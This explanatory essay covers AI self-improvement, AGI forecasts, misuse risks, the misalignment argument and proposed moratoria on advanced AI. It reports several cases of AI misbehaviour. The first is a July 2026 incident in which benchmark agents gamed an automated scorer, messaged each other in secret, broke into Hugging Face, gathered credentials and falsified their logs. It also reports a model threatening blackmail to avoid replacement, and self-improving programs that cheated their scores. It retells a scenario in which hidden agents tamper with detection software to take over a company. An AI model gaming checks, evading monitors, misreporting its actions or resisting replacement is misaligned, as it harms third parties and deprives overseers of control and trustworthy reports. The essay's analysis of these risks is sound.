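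Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, stresses METR's close ties to the industry and the timing of its report, which came out weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors may well like to hear that a company's product is improving itself. But METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic had also publicly reported less acceleration than METR found, which is hard to explain if the company was exaggerating for investors.

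Employees' own estimates are much less reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Staff gave them with little thought, and a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. In May 2026, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

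A doubled pace does not prove the third premise, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing during the year, even if no faster than before, and the loop might slow down if that growth stopped. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the review and has little confidence in the conclusion. thezvi calculates by "naive extrapolation" that AI may be less than a year from improving itself without people, but this relies heavily on one year's data from one company.

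### Research without people

METR's interviewees said that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people. When AI works alone, it still seems to lack judgement. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a July 2026 test in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, web access, time on specialised chips and $3,000 each to spend on running the model. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would for the conference.

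The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature, run hundreds of experiments and written up the results without help, but the reviewers found the experiments badly designed and the conclusions unsupported. The agents kept pursuing ideas that weren't working, even after automatic review tools had flagged many of the same faults. They weren't short of money, since each spent less than half of its budget.

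Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers were judging work that competed with their own. Anthropic has also since trained models more capable than Opus 4.8. Still, the test fits METR's finding that people and AI work faster together. The agents were good at the laborious parts of research and bad at deciding what was worth doing. If people have to keep making those decisions, the number of good researchers will limit the pace of research, however many AI assistants they have.

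On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

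OpenAI also publishes a self-improvement score. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for the previous model. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese review of the field, points out that OpenAI has not released the full set of tasks or their weights. The score therefore can't be read as the share of AI research the model can do.

More recently, therandomarchivist's personal newsletter, *2027*, reported that OpenAI had rated a model called Astra 6.2 "High" for self-improvement in November 2026. Under OpenAI's safety framework, that rating means a model helps each researcher about as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. If the report is right, the rating is further evidence that AI can greatly help researchers, but not that it can do the research alone.

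The most direct test of Good's third premise would be whether an improved system is better at making the next improvement. Huxiu describes an experimental program, AIDE², that ran unsupervised for eight days and improved itself seven times in succession. The later versions did better on new tasks, but nobody showed that they had become better at improving themselves. Wen's survey of such experiments, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), found that some systems had improved their method of improvement in limited settings, but none had done so without restriction or at a reliably increasing pace.

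Experiments like these are easy to misjudge because a program optimized for a score may learn to cheat. EURISKO, a self-modifying program from around 1981, developed a rule that got itself credited with discoveries made by other rules. AIDE² cheated less as it improved, but did not stop. An AI that graded its own research could therefore report rapid progress when it had only become better at getting high scores.

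### Forecasts and their definitions

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters use the term for different kinds of machine. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published one of the fastest, a scenario called *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI outperforms the best human programmers at coding for AI research by March 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. The group presented this as one plausible course of events, and some of its members expected it to take longer. thezvi thinks METR's finding puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. But the scenario tracks how fast researchers find better algorithms, while METR's main figure tracks test scores, so the two may not be comparable.

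In May 2026, Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast covers only AI development, and an AI could meet his definition but still be poor at other jobs, such as law.

On the forecasting website Metaculus, members of the public predict when two kinds of general AI will arrive. The easier one has to pass a Turing test, do well on school-level mathematics and language problems, and learn to play an old video game. In July 2026 the forecasters' combined estimate was August 2028. The harder one also has to answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, and the estimate for it was October 2032. A lack of capable robots could delay the harder one even if the software were ready.

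The Forecasting Research Institute uses a stricter definition of AGI, under which a system must outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected this by 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of past predictions) by 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

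The definitions explain only part of the gap between the forecasts. Clark's AI researcher could exist in 2028 and the institute's AGI in 2050 without either forecast being wrong. But if Good's third premise were true, an AI that could build its own successor should soon lead to one that could also do the work of other professions. Someone who accepts Clark's date and also expects to wait two decades for AGI must therefore believe that something would slow the process, such as a shortage of chips or a lack of data about how lawyers and managers do their jobs.

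The slower forecasters have made some recent errors. The institute says that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on AI tests. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that one measure of AI progress would be growing three times as fast by 2029. A year later, METR found a twofold acceleration on a different measure, which makes a tripling look more likely than either group thought. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who takes rapid progress seriously, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. This suggests that forecasts from before November 2026, including all those above, are out of date, but it doesn't show that the fast forecasts are right.

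### Whether self-improving AGI is still theoretical

The doctors were right in May 2023 to call self-improving AGI theoretical, both in its generality and in its ability to improve itself. A machine that improves itself without people is still theoretical. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the RAND research institute, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. Companies could have undisclosed ones, but METR saw Anthropic's internal data and still described AI's role there as mainly assistance.

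The description no longer fits the feedback loop itself. Anthropic's staff use each model to help build the next, which has probably sped up their progress considerably. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but added that those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning of dangerous acceleration. Regulators now have something to measure, which they did not in 2023, but as Sarma and colleagues point out, no company systematically reports how much of its research AI does or how much of its progress comes from AI's ideas.

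## How general AI could cause mass death

Armitage sees two dangers in general AI, misuse and misalignment, and either could lead to mass death. Faster self-improvement would leave less time to prepare for them, but both could happen without it. For example, a terrorist could misuse an AI that simply knows more biology than he does.

### Cyberattacks and engineered pathogens

Armitage lists three kinds of misuse: disinformation, cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware, which locks a hospital's computers until the hospital pays, killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Armitage worries that attackers using AI could also alter health records or interfere with patient monitors. But even a thousand times as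 many deaths as the ransomware estimate would be far fewer than a severe pandemic causes.

Engineered pathogens are a more likely route to mass death. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, put the toll of the 1918 influenza at 1–5% of the world's population, or roughly 80 to 400 million people today. Killing everyone would be much harder, because a disease would have to reach nearly all humans and kill nearly all of those it reached. They know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could do this. For engineered pathogens, they cite a pair of researchers who call the likelihood of extinction "extremely low", and the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts it as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think the most plausible route to extinction may be one or more pathogens combined with other factors.

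Few groups would want to cause such a pandemic, and some that might have wanted one did not have the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and an apocalyptic ideology. It killed people with nerve gas in the 1990s, but its attempts to use anthrax as a weapon failed. The worry is that AI could give a similar group the skill it lacks.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots help beginners do laboratory work in biology. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The participants had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to complete tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading chatbots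 of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). These results give no sign that AI helped, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the share of finishers from about 7% to 12%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about two times in three.

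The chatbot users did make more partial progress, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results, and estimated that AI made a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. But the chatbots often got details wrong in the harder work, and their users lost confidence in them over the weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

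The trial can't show what later models would do. Hong and colleagues point out that newer, specialised systems make fewer of the errors that held their participants back, and that people are getting better at using AI. The trial also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might have some training. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

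Nobody has published a comparable trial of the models of 2026, so the main evidence about them comes from the companies that make them. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The finding of significant uplift is compatible with the trial, because trained staff can recognise chatbot mistakes that a novice would often miss. Anthropic sets its own threshold and has an obvious interest in finding that its product falls below it. Its admission of significant uplift is more credible, since it gains little commercially from saying so.

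On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to its full abilities, and the public version refuses advanced requests. Such safeguards are the main defence against misuse, but they are designed for cases where the dangerous instructions come from a person.

### The argument from misalignment

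Misalignment needs no malicious person. The argument for it has five premises:

1. Capable AI systems will pursue goals.
2. Those goals may differ from ours.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve after being switched off, so systems with many different goals will seek resources and avoid shutdown.
4. People could not stop a system far more capable than they are.
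5. People could die as a result.

Until recently, the evidence for these premises came mostly from theory and small experiments. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI provided a much larger test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but within days about 700 of them had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, then spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

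Some of the benchmark's tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that could not pass honestly looked for ways to cheat and found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, so they spent most of their effort trying to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to evade, and they could have passed with the answers they already had.

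According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI's staff did not notice any of this at the time. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruders had reached its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, about a week after the attack.

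The investigators were not fully independent. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact what they wrote, although they say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They had no access to the model that did most of the hacking, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype never intended for release. There was so much text that they relied on AI to read much of it. Commenters on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that this AI was mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and that it tended to describe the agents' behaviour too kindly. These limits are more likely to have led the investigators to miss bad behaviour than to report any that did not happen.

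The attack was unusually large, but it was not the only incident of its kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

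### Borrowed goals and wrong goals

In the first premise, having a goal means steering towards an outcome and finding another way when something blocks the path. It doesn't require feelings or desires. By this definition the agents at OpenAI had goals, because they kept trying for days to get a passing score, even as one plan after another failed. Companies have a reason to build such agents because customers will pay more for one that finishes a job than for one that gives up.

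The best objection is that language models have no lasting goals of their own. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, argues that the classic warnings assumed a machine with one fixed, final goal, whereas a chatbot serves millions of users with different goals and holds those goals "as a river contains water". This is a good reply to stories about a machine that plots for decades, but a weaker one to what happened in July. Each agent's goal came from its task and would have ended with its run, but agents passed unfinished work to others, so the group in effect pursued the same aim for longer than many of its agents ran.

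The second premise follows from how developers train AI. They reward results, and the system learns whatever earned the reward, which may not be what they intended. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a coin that always lay at the far right of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right. Armitage gives hypothetical examples, such as an AI that reduces deaths in childbirth by forcing women to be sterilised. *Trust and Cooperation* describes a similar failure in game theory, in which a program that maximises a measure with no term for trust will deliberately exploit whoever trusts it.

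The July attack shows that AI agents can understand what is wrong with an action and still take it. The obvious reply to Armitage's example is that any modern chatbot can infer that a health minister who wants fewer deaths in childbirth doesn't want forced sterilisation. Estep adds that models learn from an enormous body of human writing and so already share many human values. But in their written reasoning during the attack, agents identified attacking Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

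At least one agent refused, reasoning that the activity was malicious. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary published under the report's title, adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. The setting also encouraged cheating, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, given some of them impossible tasks and plenty of time, and left off safeguards it uses in its public products. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. The attack is therefore strong evidence that an AI's goals can diverge from its makers', but it provides little information about how often this happens in ordinary use.

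### Resources and shutdown

Philosophers call the third premise instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that money, computing power and continued existence are useful for almost any goal, so machines with very different goals would seek the same things. Estep quotes Stuart Russell's point that even a machine built to fetch coffee has to continue existing to do it.

In 2025 Anthropic tested this by placing models in a fictional company where an executive planned to replace them. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the executive's affair in 96% of runs. Estep thinks such behaviour is mimicry, because models are trained on countless stories in which people and machines fight to survive, and a scenario with a secret affair and an impending shutdown readily prompts another. He also points out that nobody has identified a clear mechanism that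 would give a language model a drive to preserve itself.

Mimicry is a plausible explanation for the blackmail, though a machine that copied a fictional killer would be just as deadly. It explains the July attack less well, since the agents gathered passwords, computing power and access to other systems to help them cheat, as they explained in their reasoning. Bostrom predicted this convergence, at least for resources.

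The evidence on shutdown, by contrast, suggests that the agents had no strong drive to survive. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks or end their own runs, so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. Agents acting as recruiters looked for those with little budget left and pressed them to agree. This is still consistent with instrumental convergence, because an agent doesn't need to survive if its copies can finish the job. A large group of agents could be hard to stop even if none of them tried to save itself, so it may be a mistake to focus on a single machine guarding its off switch.

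### Whether people could stop it

Nobody can beat the best chess programs, and supporters of the fourth premise think a conflict with a superintelligence would go the same way. Armitage adds that a system might behave well during training and act differently once people relied on it. By the time they noticed, they might be too late to correct it.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), an essay by one of the three investigators, gives a more concrete account. Cotra describes agents that secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company and tamper with the software meant to detect them. The company keeps building better models and giving them more of its work, and the hidden agents recruit each new model. Eventually the agents control the company while governments and armies depend on its products. Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six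 months. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of half a year earlier, the July attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

That is her personal impression, and she gives no way to measure the distance. The attack ended quite easily. Its main coordinators stopped running on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. OpenAI later deactivated the main model. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

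Yet OpenAI had not noticed some of what the agents were doing, so it could not stop it. Greenblatt says that agents kept compromising OpenAI's systems after 13 July, a period the investigators were not allowed to examine. The agents had also begun to falsify the records that a human investigator would read. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries about what an agent had done, although the false entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

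The attack therefore gives the fourth premise only partial support. A leading company failed to notice hundreds of misbehaving agents for a week, but people were able to shut them down once somebody looked. The premise concerns far more capable systems, so stopping the agents of 2026 does not refute it. Nobody can test the premise properly until such a system exists, which makes it weaker as a scientific claim.

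### From lost control to deaths

An AI system that nobody can stop might leave people alive but powerless, which many writers would still count as an existential catastrophe. Armitage gives three ways it could instead cause extinction. The system might deliberately exterminate people, take resources they need to live, or kill them as a side effect of something else. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins illustrate the last with a machine that changes the Earth's environment on a huge scale because it is indifferent to human survival.

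Human extinction would be difficult to cause because people live almost everywhere and respond to threats. A catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone and leave the survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. An AI would also depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines, so it would destroy itself if it killed them before robots could take over that work. One commenter on Cotra's post listed possible methods, including a biological attack, nuclear weapons and a sudden robot coup, and thought most of them would not be available within six months. These are strong reasons to doubt that AI will cause extinction in the next few years, but they become weaker as factories and armies automate.

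Causing mass death would take much less than causing extinction. An agent that disabled a power grid to reach some unrelated goal could kill patients on ventilators, and then many others if the water supply failed. No published account of the July attack reports any deaths. Wijk and colleagues were not asked to examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, so the attack provides almost no evidence on the fifth premise. It doesn't show whether an agent that will break into a technology company for a test score would also break into a hospital.

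### Guesses about extinction

People in the field often give a personal estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, known as p(doom). Axios reports estimates of 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10–25% from Dario Amodei. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, puts it at 10–20%. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a figure above 10% for the next decade. Hinton called this "not unreasonable".

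Some people giving these figures mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control, and most give no date. Hinton told CNN that anybody who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

A survey relies less on the views of famous individuals, but its answers are still guesses. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Armitage used for his AGI dates. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or an equally bad outcome. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%.

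Estimates vary partly because the argument has five premises, and small disagreements about each one multiply. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a similar calculation with six premises to estimate a risk of about 5% by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. The method makes disagreements easier to locate, but each input is still a judgement. It can also underestimate the risk, because a long list of premises makes any conclusion look unlikely and leaves out other routes to the same disaster.

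Estimates of the risk from natural disasters have much stronger evidence behind them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a calculation, based on how long humans and their close relatives have survived, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. Hubinger's figure is equivalent to about 1% a year, roughly 9,000 times that limit. Nobody can check his figure in the same way because there is no comparable record for AI.

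### LeCun, Ball and the power that people hand over

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", Axios reports. In a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that humans have that wish because they, unlike machines, evolved in competitive social groups. He also thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence, which would make the machine in the fourth premise a distant prospect.

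LeCun's point about domination is right, but it doesn't answer the third premise, which doesn't require an AI to want to dominate. The agents in July showed no sign of trying to rule anyone. They were trying to pass a test, and they broke into a company because it seemed useful. LeCun's doubts about language models weaken the argument more, since people should be able to stop a machine that cannot outthink them.

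The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect magazine, thinks AI companies have been allowed to set the terms of the debate. He thinks they present the technology as dangerous because this flatters the men who make it by suggesting they are geniuses. He is dismayed that journalists hardly asked where the claims of Hubinger and his former colleague Jacob Coxon came from, and assumed that the people who build AI know best. This is a fair criticism of the probability estimates, which people tend to accept on authority. But a claim can serve a company's interests and still be true. Hinton left Google to speak more freely, and the first public report of the July attack came from the victim.

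Another group of sceptics thinks the danger lies in the power people give a system, whatever its intelligence. The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, argues along these lines. Even a brilliant program can do little without human help if it can only print text on a screen, but a crude one connected to missiles could start a war. Estep reaches a similar view by a different argument. He observes that people already protect AI from interference, improve it, and buy it more chips and electricity, all of which it would do for itself according to the theory of instrumental convergence. He expects people to hand over control gradually, without any machine having to seize it.

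If these sceptics are right, the remedy is to limit what AI systems can reach. One commenter on Cotra's post asked why OpenAI had not run its tests on computers with no internet connection, and there is no very good answer. But power and intelligence are harder to separate than this suggests. OpenAI had not given the agents access to Hugging Face or permission to talk to one another. They got into Hugging Face and talked to one another anyway because they were good at finding weaknesses, and a more capable system would presumably find more. Limits on access are therefore most useful before AI becomes better at evading them than people are at setting them.

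### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Jecker and colleagues object that warnings of extinction sell "too well". A biased algorithm or a false medical claim looks trivial next to the end of humanity, so the people AI harms today lose attention and money to people who might die in future. They also suspect that many who warn of extinction care too much about the trillions of people who might one day live and too little about the oppressed people alive now. They would rather start with the power of the technology companies.

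Kelly (2024), in *Three key misconceptions in the debate about AI and existential risk*, replies that society must deal with every credible existential threat in parallel rather than rank them. His reply is incomplete because money, journalists' time and parliamentary hours are limited, and using them on one threat leaves less for the others. Kelly also assumes that the threat from AI is credible, which many of the critics dispute.

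Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States news headlines about AI, some of which warned of catastrophe. Those who read the warnings became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. The strongest version of the objection, that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms, is therefore unlikely to be true of the public. The experiment doesn't show how governments and charities divide their budgets, which matters most to patients whom biased algorithms have overlooked.

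The complaint about future generations is easier to answer. More than eight billion people are alive now, and their deaths would matter to a doctor even if no one else counted. The two kinds of harm also overlap more than either side tends to admit. Hugging Face has already been harmed, and the monitoring that would have caught those agents in July is also what people would need against a more dangerous system.

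## What a moratorium would stop, and who has proposed one

A moratorium halts a defined activity until a stated date or until a stated condition is met. Its effect depends on what it stops, the threshold at which it applies, what would end it, whom it binds, how anyone would check compliance, and the penalty for breaking it.

A bill that Bernie Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Both the banned activity and the condition for ending the ban are clear, and building sites are hard to hide. But the bill would halt only one input to AI, so companies could go on training models in the data centres they already have.

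A prohibition has no built-in end. A licensing rule lets the activity continue for anyone who gets permission, and pacing only slows it. Campaigners don't always use the words this way. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, for example, calls for a "prohibition" but gives two conditions for lifting it, so the proposal is a moratorium, though perhaps a very long one.

### Open letters and the doctors' demand

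In March 2023 the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's earlier letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose it if companies would not agree quickly, but no leading company stopped. The signatories did not say how to measure a system's power, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or how much computing it had taken, so a rival could not have known for certain whether its next model was more powerful.

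The doctors proposed a narrower but more open-ended moratorium, which would ban self-improving AGI until effective regulation existed. They set no threshold or penalty. They also did not say how much regulation would be enough, so a government could end the moratorium with a weak law.

The institute's statement on superintelligence, published in October 2025, has gathered about 134,000 signatures. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, among the signatories. The statement calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. It names no body to judge either condition.

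### Amodei's plans for pacing

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed three steps, none of which would halt AI development: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

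Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, asks for laws. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists five proposals. Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would have "employee-like access" to each company, and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

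The power to block models would work like a licensing rule, while the waiting period would be a form of pacing. If a company finished a new model every four months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep the newest model out of AI research for half to three-quarters of each cycle. Researchers could presumably keep using the previous model, so the wait would slow the feedback loop of self-improvement without stopping it.

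thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents the five proposals as a minimum. He rejects a full halt, however, as "both infeasible and undesirable".

### The British and American bills

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill written by ControlAI, a non-profit Miotti founded. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes almost the same wording from the bill Sobel introduced.

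Testing whether a system met this definition would be dangerous, because a positive result would mean that somebody had already built superintelligence. The draft therefore also restricts "precursors" to superintelligence. These include computing power, which suppliers would have to track, and four skills: hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. Ministers would set precautions that developers had to take to avoid materially improving a system's ability to use any of these skills without real human direction.

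The draft goes furthest on automated AI research, which it would make a crime in itself. The maximum penalty would be life imprisonment, the same as for developing superintelligence. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would order the destruction of the models involved. The ban would cover work carried out in Britain, such as Google DeepMind's in London, but not work OpenAI does entirely in California.

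In the United States, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and place a moratorium on other advanced AI until a new federal agency had set rules for safety and the review of models. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the moratorium would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

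Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, the model that the signatories of the 2023 letter took as their limit. The American pause would therefore begin at about half the amount of computation already used to train GPT-4.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described the permanent ban in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies it to AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. Their press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, applies it to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. A company could plausibly argue that its chatbot does not exceed people in most domains, but it would have more trouble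 denying that the chatbot matches them at a broad range of tasks. Under the summary's wording, the ban on superintelligence might include what most people call AGI.

| Proposal | What it would stop or slow | What would end it | Whom it would bind | How anyone would check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All AI labs | Publicly, by no stated method | None |
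| Doctors' demand, May 2023 | Developing self-improving AGI | Effective regulation | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | The pace of progress | Not stated | Companies and countries that agree | Outside evaluators | None |
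| Amodei's outline for a law, November 2026 | Unsafe models, and the use of new models to build successors | Passing safety tests, and a wait of 60–90 days | Companies with the most advanced models | Evaluators and independent tests | Government could block a model |
| ControlAI's draft for Britain | Superintelligence and automated AI research | Nothing | Anyone doing the work in Britain | Registers of computing power, inspections, whistleblowers | Up to life in prison; fines |
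| Bill by Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, and other systems above 10²⁵ operations | Nothing for superintelligence; new federal rules for the rest | Any person or entity | Monitoring by a new agency | Up to 20 years in prison; closure of the company |

### A protein model, a chatbot and a research agent

None of these proposals would stop the typical protein-folding models that chemists use to look for new drugs. These models do one kind of task and need far less computing than a chatbot. ESM3, one of the largest protein models of 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A protein model could help someone design a toxin, but ControlAI's draft counts the ability to develop weapons only when a system can do so with little real human involvement, so a tool that a chemist runs and interprets does not qualify. If protein models grew more than tenfold, however,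 the American pause could catch them, because its threshold applies regardless of a model's purpose.

The proposals differ much more on an upgrade to a general chatbot. Suppose a company wants to train a better version with 10²⁶ operations. The 2023 letter would have delayed the training for at least six months, and the American bill would delay it until the new agency had its rules in place. Under Amodei's outline, the company could go ahead if the model passed its assessments and tests. The doctors' demand and the statement on superintelligence would apply only if the upgrade produced the kind of machine they describe.

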